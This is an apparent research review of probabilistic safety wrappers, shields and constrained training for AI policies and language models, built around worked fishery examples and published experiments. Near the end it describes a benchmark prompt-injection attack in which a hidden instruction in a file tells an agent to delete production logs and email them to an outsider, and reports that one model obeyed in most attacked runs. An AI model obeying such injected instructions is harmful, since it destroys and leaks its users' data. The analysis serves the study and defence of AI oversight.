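Other agents cause a similar problem. Großmann argues that safety does not carry over from single systems to groups of them. Suppose two ports share a depleted fish stock, and each has a wrapper that limits the risk of collapse within the year to 10%, calculated as if the other port were closed. Each wrapper allows a small quota. Together the ports catch 4, close to the large quota of 5, which has a 50% chance of destroying the stock. One wrapper for the whole stock would solve this, if the two ports could agree on one. Otherwise each wrapper's model has to cover anything the other port might do, and the wrapper may then block all fishing.

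### From a general method to software and chips

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put the ideas of guaranteed safe AI into practice through a programme that Dalrymple led. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original aim in early 2024 was to demonstrate that the most advanced AI can deliver economic value in business-critical and safety-critical domains. One branch was to develop a general-purpose workflow for this, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that branch as cancelled.

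ARIA (2025) explains that the programme's leaders stopped selecting a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. They thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and they expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the required capabilities anyway. By mid-2026 Dalrymple had become a technical advisor and Ammann the programme director. ARIA now concentrates on mathematical tools for assurance and their use in cybersecurity, and it has also named microelectronics as a likely early application.

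The official reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, so the change does not prove that the critics were right about open settings. It does bring the programme closer to what some critics thought worth keeping. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed most of the proposals as immature but considered software security a realistic use.

### Where the assumptions can plausibly hold

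The objections have much less force where outcomes follow known rules or repeat very often, where every action has to pass one gate, and where the surroundings do not adapt to the policy. It also helps if software can recognise harm and a halt is safe. Tax rates and public spending, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's own examples, meet almost none of these conditions. Some other settings come much closer:

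- File systems and databases in a sandbox. Code determines what each command does, the operating system can serve as the gate, and logs accumulate quickly. Commands that run unfamiliar programs or contact outside machines have to stay off the list.
- The design of chips and critical software, if the agent can only submit a design and a verifier checks it before anyone builds or installs it.
- Controllers for aircraft, drones and medical devices. Engineers understand the physics and can restrict the operating conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing work of this kind. Self-driving cars are a harder case because they share the road with people.
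- Large numbers of similar administrative decisions with small, reversible effects, such as the order in which an office processes routine applications. Thousands of outcomes a year could support an estimate of the model's error, as long as applicants do not learn to game the rule.
- A real fishery, at the edge of what is feasible, if inspectors can enforce the quotas and biologists have long records from many comparable stocks.

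## Which probability each method bounds

"At most a 1% probability of a destructive state" can mean several things, even where all the assumptions hold, as they nearly might for a file system in a sandbox. The 1% may be the chance that a sound decision turns out badly, the chance that unrepresentative data made a bad decision look sound, or the probability an authority still assigns to a theory in which disaster is certain.

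### Three sources of chance

The environment is still random even when the model is perfect. For example, a depleted fish stock has a 1% chance of collapse in every closed season, independent of earlier seasons.

Samples and logs add a second kind of chance, usually only once, when someone computes an estimate. If twenty recorded seasons happen to contain no collapse, the same error affects every decision based on those records.

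Uncertainty about the true model comes from missing knowledge, not from a random draw. When three biologists disagree about the risk of collapse, at most one of them is right, and the probabilities assigned to their views express only how well the evidence supports each one. More evidence can reduce this uncertainty, but it cannot make the stock less fragile.

The difference matters as soon as someone repeats an action. The three hypotheses above, with weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, put the risk of an action at 0.1%, 5% and 90%, so the average risk is 1.44%. If that risk came entirely from chance in the environment, a hundred uses would cause harm at least once with a probability of 77%. But most of it comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. If the first hypothesis is true, the probability of harm over a hundred uses is only 9.5%, and the weighted average over all three is about 19%.

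Some guarantees combine two probabilities. Baheri and Wei limit the chance of harm during a task to ε, and this limit is correct with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, the chance of harm in the first task, calculated before anyone collects the logs, is at most 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. If the certificate is correct, about a hundred of a thousand tasks could end in harm. The same certificate covers all thousand tasks, so there is at most a 5% chance that it is wrong for all of them.

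### From an average to a probability

In the definition of a δ-ω-safe policy, δ bounds only the probability of errors in the estimate. The definition accounts for randomness in the environment through an average, the expected attainable welfare of the next state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that their method bounds the probability of a destructive decision by any desired δ, which is correct if a destructive decision is one that brings this average below ω. But they also describe destructive decisions as actions that might lead to a destructive state, and their definition permits many such actions as long as the average stays at or above ω.

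An average does imply some limit on bad outcomes. Let X be the attainable welfare of the next state, W_max the highest possible total, and p the chance that X is below some level c, which is lower than ω. When X is below c, it contributes less than c to the average, and otherwise it contributes at most W_max. Therefore

ω ≤ E[X] ≤ p c + (1 − p) W_max

and solving for p gives

p ≤ (W_max − ω) / (W_max − c)

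This is Markov's inequality applied to the shortfall W_max − X. Without more information, this limit can't be improved, because a gamble between a perfect state and one just below c can come as close to it as we like. On a scale from 0 to 100, the limits are as follows.

| ω | Chance of falling below 80 | Below 50 | Below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | no limit | 80% | 44% |
| 90 | 50% | 20% | 11% |
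| 99 | 5% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 99.5 | 2.5% | 1% | 0.6% |

An authority that sets ω at 90 accepts up to a 20% chance of falling below 50, though it may think it has ruled out anything much worse than 90. To limit that chance to 1%, it has to set ω at 99.5.

The formula doesn't limit the probability of falling below ω itself. Suppose ω is 90, and an action leads to a state with an attainable welfare of 89.9 with a probability of 99% and to a perfect state otherwise. The average is just above 90, so the action is safe by the definition, even though it almost always leads to a destructive state. The damage is slight in this case, but the framework defines "destructive" only as "below ω".

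In the fishery, setting ω to 50 rules out a small quota in a depleted year, because the expected attainable welfare after it is 49.6. With ω at 49, the definition would allow that quota, although it carries a 10% chance of immediate collapse. The threshold of 50 seemed to work well only because it happened to lie between 49.6 and the closed season's 58.0.

Raising ω to 99.5 is impractical. With utilities between 0 and 10 and γ at 0.9, the wrapper could then admit an action only if its margin α were at most 0.45. Even with unlimited samples and foresight, the divergence between the model and the world would have to be at most about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. That is stricter than the limit for near-optimal policies with a tolerance of 10%, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer already considered unrealistic.

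A wrapper could instead estimate the probability directly. It already draws possible next states and estimates the attainable welfare of each one, so it could count how many are bad instead of averaging them. If the divergence is 0.0001, the inequalities that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use imply that the model can understate the chance of any event by at most 0.7 percentage points and misjudge a state's attainable welfare by at most about 14 points out of 100. In that case, if at most 0.3% of the sampled states have an estimate below 64.2, the true chance of falling below 50 is at most 1%, apart from sampling error. This test tolerates a divergence about a thousand times larger than the test based on averages does. Berdoz and Wattenhofer do not consider this test, although it would match the idea of a bounded probability much better.

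### What a stop implies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer claim that when a wrapped policy stops because no action is admitted, "with high probability, the society is currently not in a destructive state". The claim presumably rests on the previous decision having passed the check, but passing only means that the next state was acceptable on average.

The stop is also evidence that the state is bad, because a wrapper is more likely to find no acceptable action in a bad state than in a good one. The fishery with a perfect model shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose ω is 55, so the wrapper's threshold is 0.9 × 55 + 10 = 59.5, and the policy proposes a large quota every year.

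While the stock is healthy, the wrapper allows the large quota, which has an action value of 65.1. The expected attainable welfare afterwards is 61.3, so the action is also safe by the definition. Eventually the stock is depleted and the highest action value falls to 52.2, so the wrapper blocks every action and the policy stops. The attainable welfare of a depleted stock is also 52.2, which is below ω, so every stop happens in a destructive state and the claim fails with certainty.

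If ω were 50, the policy would stop in the same place and the claim would be true, since 52.2 is above 50. The claim can therefore hold in some cases, but it does not follow from the theorem. It also has no basis if the wrapper stops at the first decision, before it has approved anything. An authority should treat a stop as a warning and examine the current state separately.

### A thousand decisions

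Suppose δ is 0.001 and the wrapper makes a thousand independent checks, one for each decision. If each check fails with the full probability that δ allows, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the checks share assessors, their failures are no longer independent and may cluster.

A failed check can lead to disaster only if the action is unsafe and the policy proposes it, which an honest policy may never do. But if the wrapper draws fresh samples for every proposal, a hostile policy can propose the same unsafe action a thousand times in the same state, again with up to a 63% chance that the wrapper approves it at least once. To prevent this, the wrapper should store its first verdict for each action until the state changes.

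The proof applies δ to only one action at a time, although the wording of the definition could also mean that δ covers all admitted actions together. Three actions at each of a thousand decisions require 3,000 estimates, and the chance that at least one fails could reach 95%.

Their analysis of near-optimal policies accounts for repeated decisions, but their definition of a safe policy does not. In the analysis, the guarantee over k steps holds with probability at least 1 − 2kδ, because at each step the estimates must be accurate for both the best action and the one the policy chooses.

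An authority can again correct for this by dividing δ by the number of estimates. To keep the chance of any failure among the 3,000 checks at 1%, it only has to raise the margin in the earlier example from 0.478 to about 0.495.

No choice of δ reduces the chance that comes from the environment. With ω at 99.5, each decision may carry a 1% chance of falling below 50, and over a hundred such decisions the chance of at least one fall would be 63%. Keeping that total at 1% would require an ω of 99.995. A rule that applies to one decision at a time is unsuited to limiting the total. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has the same weakness, because its δ covers every moment but its limit on harm applies to a single action.

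A risk budget for a whole run, such as the one Heck and colleagues use, covers accumulated risk, but only until the run ends. If an agent performs a thousand tasks, each with a budget of 1%, the budgets allow about ten incidents on average. This is less of a problem for a society, which has only one run, provided the run is long enough to include everyone the authority wants to protect.

### Limits built into training

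A developer can also build a limit into the policy itself. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a limit b to the ordinary kind. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ b

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps. This again limits an average. It becomes a limit on the probability of ruin if the cost is 1 on first entering a bad state and 0 otherwise, and if there is no discounting. With γ at 0.9, a policy that is certain to cause ruin after 44 years has an expected cost of 0.9⁴⁴, which is just below 0.01. It therefore meets a "1%" limit.

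*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this framework to language models. Developers commonly train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences, which serve as the reward. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones.

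They began with the requirement that no answer may have a positive cost. Since standard training methods cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

E[cost] + d ≤ 0

Here d is an adjustable constant that makes the limit stricter, unrelated to the divergence d. Training multiplies the cost by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the average cost is too high and falls when it is low enough. After three rounds of training the model Alpaca-7B, human evaluators found its answers more helpful and less harmful.

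Very harmless answers can still offset harmful ones in the average. If 90% of answers have a cost of −10 and 10% have a cost of 50, the average is −4 and the model passes with d at zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that costs lie between −C_max and C_max. The chance of a harmful answer is then at most 1 − d/C_max, by the same argument as for ω. This bound is 1 when d is zero, so it doesn't limit the chance at all, and lowering it to 1% requires d to be 99% of C_max.

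Two later papers extend the method. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers conversations with no fixed end and limits the discounted sum of costs. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires the limits to hold with high probability for every policy run during training, including the slightly altered versions the algorithm tests to collect feedback. This matters if people are exposed to the model while it learns.

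### Testing the trained model on separate data

Training to meet a limit does not guarantee that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test with a statistical guarantee. They set aside part of the data, train a candidate on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit, and then measure the cost of the candidate's answers to the reserved prompts. The upper confidence limit for the average is

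average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

for m answers, where t depends on δ and m. If this is at most zero, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe by definition and leaves the developer to decide what to do, for example to go back to an earlier model.

The method has at most a δ chance of returning a model whose true average cost is too high, which can happen when the test data is unrepresentative. Because the test limits only the average cost, a model that passes can still give many harmful answers. Suppose 4,000 reserved answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. With δ at 10%, the upper limit on the average is about −0.4, and the model passes. But if the costs follow a normal distribution, 46% of the answers have a cost above zero, which means they are harmful.

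The models in the experiments did far better than this, and the cost model rated 97% to 99% of their answers safe. That figure is only as reliable as the cost model, and δ does not cover the cost model's mistakes. The guarantee also assumes that the average measured cost is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

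Thirty trials tested the guarantee with δ at 10%, and none failed. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, this would happen 4% of the time, so the result is decent evidence that the rate is below δ but little evidence that it is much lower. The printed algorithm also mistakenly compares the average cost with zero even when the developer has chosen a stricter limit, which makes the test too lenient in those cases.

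*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that RAD, a later method by Chittepu and colleagues (2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. That is closer to what an authority worried about rare disasters would want.

### Safety with probability one

The strongest promise comes from a method that leaves the model's weights alone and controls how it composes each answer. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give every answer a safety budget. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token can add to the cost. With z as the remaining budget, the update after each token is

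new z = (z − cost of the token) / γ

Costs cannot be negative, so a harmless sentence cannot make up for a harmful one. If the budget runs out, the answer receives an infinite penalty.

Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget almost surely (with probability one), because any nonzero chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite. An average can therefore rule out an event completely, but only if the event is infinitely bad. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's utilities have a lowest value, so enough good outcomes can always offset a bad one.

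This is also easier for generating text than for governing a society, because the environment adds no randomness. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is the old text plus that token. The theorem covers the cost that a cost function assigns to the text, not what a reader does with the text.

The working system, InferenceGuard, departs from the theorem. Its penalty for overspending is large but finite, so if that penalty is 1,000, a policy with an expected penalty of 5 could still overspend 0.5% of the time. It also samples a limited number of continuations and keeps the best ones. One version uses a small trained network to predict whether an answer will stay within budget. That network reads the model's internal states, which an authority could not do if the model were a black box.

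In tests on a standard set of harmful and harmless prompts, 91.04% of answers stayed within budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, as the underlying model, and 100% did with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. About one in eleven Alpaca-7B answers went over budget, so "almost surely" applies to the ideal policy and not the software. Ji and colleagues did not address deliberate attempts to trick the model, which they leave for future work.

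### The methods compared

Symbols in brackets mark the limit that each method sets. "Environment" includes any random choices by the policy.

| Method | What it bounds | Time span | Source of chance | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and Wattenhofer | Wrongly admitting an action after which average attainable welfare is below ω (δ) | One action in one state | Sampled futures and assessors; environment only averaged | Known limit on the model's error; stable, comparable utilities |
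| Jansen and colleagues | An action's lowest possible risk relative to the safest action's | One decision | Environment | Exact transition probabilities |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Failure of the safest continuation (θ) | The next h steps, renewed at each decision | Environment | Accurate learned probabilities; some action within the limit |
| Heck and colleagues, safe shields | Ever reaching a listed bad state (ν) | One run | Environment | Exact transition probabilities |
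| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, robust shield | Reaching a listed bad state (risk budget); a false limit (δ) | One run | Environment; samples | Known possible transitions or a minimum probability; declared budgets |
| Baheri and Wei | Irreversible harm (ε); a false certificate (δ) | One task of T calls | Environment; logs | Predicates that capture everything relevant; known possible outcomes; safe halt |
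| Wang and colleagues | Error above ε in the predicted chance of staying safe (δ) | From the current state onwards | Logs | Agent behaves as it did in the logs |
| Bengio and colleagues, dependent data | Estimated harm from an action; an estimate below the true risk (δ) | One action for harm; all decisions for δ | Environment; observations; ignorance, by taking the worst plausible hypothesis | Truth among the hypotheses, with enough prior weight; exact calculations |
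| Cohen and Hutter | First occurrence of an unprecedented event without the mentor's choosing it | Agent's whole operation | Observations; ignorance, by taking the worst plausible model | True model and its doubles among the hypotheses |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Added chance of catastrophe compared with a mentor | T rounds | Environment | Safe mentor with a learnable policy; similar situations call for similar actions |
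| Prinster and colleagues | Average loss | Next comparable case | Environment and calibration data together | Trusted policy; stable environment |
| Duffey | Breaking a constraint (ε); average loss in the worst runs (κ) | One simulated run | Environment; range of possible worlds | Realistic simulations |
| Constrained Markov decision process | Average discounted cost (b) | One run | Environment, only averaged | Training finds a policy that meets the limit |
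| Dai and colleagues | Average learned cost | One answer | Prompts and answers, only averaged | Accurate cost model; successful training |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Returning a model whose average learned cost is too high (δ) | One trained model | Test data; prompts and answers only averaged | Accurate cost model; unchanged kinds of prompts |
| Ji and colleagues | Exceeding the cost budget (probability zero) | One answer | Model's choice of tokens | Accurate, non-negative costs; an exactly optimal policy |

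## How much performance the restriction leaves

If halting is safe, a wrapper that always halts satisfies any risk limit, but the policy never gets to act. Baheri and Wei call such a wrapper "safe and useless". A low risk figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the policy can still do with the wrapper in place.

### When the wrapper refuses everything

A cautious test and a poor world model can unintentionally make a wrapper useless. Berdoz and Wattenhofer warn that their wrapper will refuse every action if its model is too inaccurate. They do not calculate the threshold of inaccuracy, but it can be derived from their formula.

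The wrapper admits an action only if its estimated value is at least γω + U_max + α, where α is the margin for errors in the model and the samples. No estimate can exceed W_max, the highest possible discounted total, which equals U_max/(1 − γ). An action can therefore pass only if

γω + U_max + α ≤ W_max

Since W_max − U_max equals γW_max, this simplifies to

α ≤ γ(W_max − ω)

If the margin is any larger, the wrapper blocks every action in every state, however good the action is.

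The most generous case sets ω at the lowest possible total, so that no state counts as destructive. It also gives the wrapper unlimited samples and foresight, and an answer from every citizen. Only the model's error is then left in the margin, at 2ΔU d′/(1 − γ)². The gap between the highest and lowest totals is ΔU/(1 − γ), so the condition becomes d′ ≤ γ(1 − γ)/2. For small divergences d′ is √(d/2), which gives

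d ≤ γ²(1 − γ)²/2

The table shows this limit for several discount factors, and the stricter limit for when ω is halfway between the lowest and highest totals. The errors are in percentage points, for an event whose true chance is 50%.

| γ | Largest d, lowest ω | Error at even odds | Largest d, ω halfway | Error at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 12 | 0.0078 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0041 | 4.5 | 0.0010 | 2.2 |
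| 0.95 | 0.0011 | 2.4 | 0.00028 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |

Welfare thirty years away counts for 4% of its full value at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 74% at γ = 0.99, so a wrapper for pensions or climate policy belongs near the bottom of the table. It takes about 470 independent trials to confirm with 95% confidence that a model's probability for an even-odds event is within 4.5 percentage points of the true one, and about 39,000 to confirm that it is within half a point.

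Rare events also leave little room for model error. At γ = 0.9, if a depleted stock has a 1% chance of collapse in a closed season and the model estimates it at 0.35%, that error uses up the whole allowance.

The wrapper can stay within the limit and still be too strict to be useful. At the limit, only an action that leads to a perfect future can pass. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, ω is zero and d is 0.001, a quarter of the limit. The margin is then 4.5 and the threshold is 5.5 out of a possible 10. Every action is safe by definition when ω is zero, but the wrapper rejects any action that keeps welfare constant at a level below 0.55.

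Part of this strictness comes from the proof. Removing the unnecessary factor of two from the model-error term would raise the limit at γ = 0.9 to about 0.016, or nine percentage points on an event with even odds. Subtracting the estimated immediate welfare, which fixed the test for short-term sacrifices, lowers the model's part of the margin by only 1%.

### What an occasional block can cost

Suppose the wrapper always leaves the policy at least one action, and in any state removes at most a fraction κ of the policy's probability (this κ is unrelated to Duffey's). We can then bound the performance loss by comparing a run with the wrapper to the same run without it.

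The two runs are identical until the first block. The chance that the first block comes at step t is at most κ. From that point on, the wrapper can lower the discounted total by at most γ^t ΔW, where ΔW is the gap between the highest and lowest totals. Adding this up over all steps gives

loss ≤ κΔW (1 + γ + γ² + …) = κΔW/(1 − γ)

With κ at 1% and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most a tenth of the whole welfare range. With γ at 0.99, the same κ allows a loss of the entire range, so the bound is useless to an authority. Because a run has only one first block, a tighter bound is κΔW/(1 − γ(1 − κ)), which is about 9% of the range at γ = 0.9 and half of it at γ = 0.99.

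κ is a maximum over all states, which an authority could hardly measure for a black box. A cruder version of the argument needs only a count. Runs without a block are unchanged, so the average loss per run cannot exceed the share of runs that contain a block, multiplied by the range of possible outcomes.

These bounds assume the worst possible performance after the first block, and they measure the loss relative to the unwrapped policy. If that policy was heading for a destructive state, a block may well improve its results.

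### What happens after a block

The fallback determines which of these outcomes occurs. Suppose the earlier fishery policy always sets a large quota when the stock is healthy. In a depleted year, it sets a large quota with probability 0.6, a small one with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.1. The wrapper blocks both quotas in depleted years, so κ is 0.9 and the bound is useless. With γ at 0.9, the results can be calculated exactly.

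| After a blocked proposal | Value from a healthy stock | Chance of collapse within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 37.8 | 79% |
| Impose a closed season, or ask until the policy proposes one | 65.1 | 3.2% |
| Ask again, halt at the fourth block in a row and close the fishery for good | 31.1 | 2.1% |
| Halt at the first block and close the fishery for good | 28.0 | 1.9% |
| Halt at the first block, with a large quota as the default from then on | 34.4 | 91% |

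The same wrapper, with the same list of admitted actions, can raise the policy's value by 72% or lower it by 26%, depending on what a halt leaves in force. A halt loses a lot of value here because it also stops the policy from managing the good years, which it would have handled well. The result in the last row is worse than having no wrapper, since collapse becomes more likely and the catch smaller. Anyone who installs a wrapper should therefore decide what a halt leaves in force before deciding how often to allow one.

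Heck and colleagues' shields never halt, because they fall back on the safest actions. If the policy gives none of these actions any probability, the shield draws one at random, whereas Berdoz and Wattenhofer's wrapper stops. Drawing at random is harmless in the fishery, where a depleted year has only one safest action, but it would be an odd way to choose between two equally safe budgets.

Baheri and Wei used three fallbacks for blocked actions. In the grid, the random and adversarial policies could choose only from admitted actions, and the competent policy would have halted at its first block. The language models could try again before halting. All three fallbacks preserve the safety guarantee, so the choice between them affects only how much work gets done. In Wang and colleagues' household tests, asking the model to reconsider let it complete far more tasks than stopping it at the same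 threshold, but more runs ended in harm.

### How much of a policy the shields leave unchanged

Heck and colleagues measured permissiveness as the share of a policy's choices that a shield allows. They simulated four tasks: a short corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries through a zone where the drone can hit other drones. In each task they tested a greedy policy that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. They tested each policy under three risk limits, for 36 combinations in total, and evaluated the shields over runs of 50 steps.

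The next table covers the greedy policies. The zero-risk shield allows only the safest actions, and in these tasks some policy can always avoid all risk. The other columns show the shield built from a log of a million steps by the same policy. The strict and middle limits were 5% and 10% in the corridor, and 1% and 5% elsewhere.

| Task | States | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed at zero risk | Strict limit | Middle limit | 20% limit |
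|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 12.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.2% | 96.8% |
| Battery | 797 | 47.9% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Small drone area | 1,859 | 24.0% | 20.7% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Large drone area | 87,000 | 91.2% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 25.6% | 74.3% |

A looser budget helps much more in some tasks than in others. In the corridor, doubling the budget from 10% to 20% raises the share of the policy's choices that the shield allows from a fifth to nearly all, because the policy's own risk of 12.5% lies between the two budgets. In the battery task, most of the greedy policy's choices are harmless, so even the strictest shield allows about three-quarters of them and a larger budget adds little.

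The shield blocks some choices even when a policy is already safe. The corridor policy is safe at the 20% limit, but the shield blocks 3% of its choices. The timid policy in the small drone area has a risk of only 1.4%, but the shield allowed 85.5% of its choices at a 5% limit, and raising the limit to 20% did not increase that share. Some interference with safe policies is unavoidable in general, by the impossibility theorem for shields, but gaps in the log probably explain much of it here.

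Shields without a safety guarantee were often more permissive, but some exceeded the risk limit in the experiments. One of them lets each action add a fixed amount to the lowest achievable risk, without tracking the total added. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It changed almost none of the greedy battery policy's choices, so the risk stayed at 47.9% under a limit of 1%. The optimistic shield allowed nearly everything the random policy did in the large drone area, and the policy crashed in about 78% of runs at every limit. The pessimistic shield is safe, but it allowed almost nothing beyond the zero-risk choices in any task.

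More logged data makes the safe shields more permissive, but in most cases the allowed share was close to its maximum after 40,000 steps. For the random policy in the small drone area, however, the shield still allowed only 72.2% of choices at every limit after a million steps, the same as the zero-risk shield, presumably because a random policy seldom repeats a whole history. A memoryless shield, which needs only the state to match, reached 81.2% at the 20% limit. But ignoring the history can also make a shield more restrictive. For the greedy policy in the large drone area, the memoryless shield allowed only 16.0% of choices, compared with 74.3% for the shield with memory.

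Starting without a log and updating the shield between runs lowered permissiveness for the greedy policy at the 20% limit by only one percentage point in the large drone area, but by twelve points in the small one.

Any wrapper also adds delay, but the delay here is small. The slowest shield handled about 700 checks a second in runs of 50 steps and 300 in runs of 200, compared with 26 years per decision in the earlier example of sparse sampling. Heck and colleagues can compute the lowest possible risk of every state in advance because they know the transition probabilities and have at most 87,000 states.

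These figures measure how often a shield interferes, which is only loosely related to how well the policy then performs. Blocking a move doesn't hurt performance if another route is just as good, but it can make the policy fail completely if there was only one route. Heck and colleagues report the risk and the share of allowed choices, but not how many deliveries arrived.

### Forbidden actions and finished tasks

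Baheri and Wei's grid illustrates how loosely the share of forbidden actions is related to lost performance. With 12,000 logged runs, their wrapper forbade 50.5% of all state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used every logged outcome instead of only the number fixed in advance. Yet a competent policy lost no performance, because it walked around the dangerous cells and never proposed a forbidden move.

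They also compared five wrappers for the file-system sandbox, all built from the same 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent. The task was to obtain confirmation and then write to a protected directory. The logs contained no harmful sequences, so each wrapper needed a way to handle actions that were not in the logs.

| Treatment of the logs | Combinations forbidden | Harm under an adversarial policy |
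|---|---|---|
| Take the logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% |
| Certify only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% |
| Forbid anything seen fewer than ten times | 80.2% | 0% |
| Use a Bayesian estimate with 95% credibility | 8.3% | 0% |
| Assume the worst plausible probabilities (Baheri and Wei) | 4.2% | 0% |

Of the 96 combinations, Baheri and Wei's method forbids about four, the Bayesian method about eight and the simple count about 77. The simple count also provides no certificate. Baheri and Wei's method is less restrictive because it allows an unfamiliar action if none of the action's possible outcomes could lead to harm.

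The scripted agent completed its task 99% of the time behind all five wrappers and never triggered a block, even with four-fifths of the table forbidden. For an agent that already does the right thing, the share of forbidden combinations barely predicts performance. It matters for agents that make mistakes or find unusual solutions, which are the agents people want a wrapper for.

In the last experiment, which used such agents, Baheri and Wei built one wrapper from the scripted agent's logs and placed it in front of that agent and three open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each language model ran at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its answers are, which made seven policies with 150 runs each. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a prompt injection attack, a hidden instruction to delete the production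 logs and email them to an outsider. Five of the seven policies had the following results.

| Policy | Harm without the wrapper | Harm with it | Success without | Success with | Blocks per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
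| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

The middle-sized model gained most, improving from 3.3% to 38.7%. It tended to change its permissions before it had confirmation, and when the wrapper refused, it asked for the confirmation it had skipped. An immediate halt would have ended those runs, so the improvement depends as much on the fallback of asking the model again as on the list of forbidden calls. Asking again did not help the smallest model at temperature 0, which opened every run with the same forbidden call, repeated its mistake and ended in a safe halt.

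The largest model caused harm only when attacked, but it then followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 runs. The wrapper prevented harm in all 31 by blocking the injected delete commands. Since 26% of the model's runs contained a block, the wrapper could have lowered its success rate by at most 26 points, but the measured change was zero. The 31 runs still did not count as successes, because they ended without the requested change.

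### What 1,050 harmless runs can establish

None of the seven policies caused harm behind the wrapper in 150 runs each, or 1,050 in total. A policy that caused harm in 2% of its runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 150 runs without harm, so the results rule out a rate above 2% for any one policy with 95% confidence. Pooling all the runs lowers the limit on the average rate to 0.29%, which still allows for 29 incidents in ten thousand such tasks.

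The pooled figure also counts some runs that tested very little. The scripted agent was harmless without the wrapper, and leaving out its 150 runs raises the limit to 0.33%. The smallest model at temperature 0 always began with the same blocked call, so its 150 runs are close to one observation repeated. The case of most interest, the largest model under attack, has only 39 runs at temperature 0. Those runs all use one type of attack and are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.4%.

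The certificate is better evidence than the count. Harm in the sandbox requires particular sequences of calls, and the wrapper blocks each sequence before it is completed. If the predicates and the list of possible outcomes are right, the expected count is zero for any policy, including a much more capable one. The runs mainly check that the software matches the assumptions in the calculation. They could not reveal kinds of harm that the sandbox does not contain, such as an email that persuades its recipient to delete the files.

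The environments are tiny. The grid has 49 cells, and a run in the 16-state sandbox ends after at most ten executed calls. Even Heck and colleagues' largest task has just 87,000 states, while a society of a hundred people, described by only one yes-or-no fact about each person, has about 10³⁰ possible states.

Making the model more realistic can also restrict the policy further, because covering every combination takes much more data. Ten more predicates would turn the sandbox's 96 combinations into about 98,000, and logging 4,000 outcomes for each would take almost 400 million calls. Real logs would have no data for many of these combinations, and the wrapper would have to block every one that might lead to harm. Raising the risk budget from 5% to 50% would probably not help much, because the wrapper treats harm after such an action as certain and would still block most of the same calls.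 The policy would regain those actions only if more data were collected or engineers could show that some outcomes are impossible.
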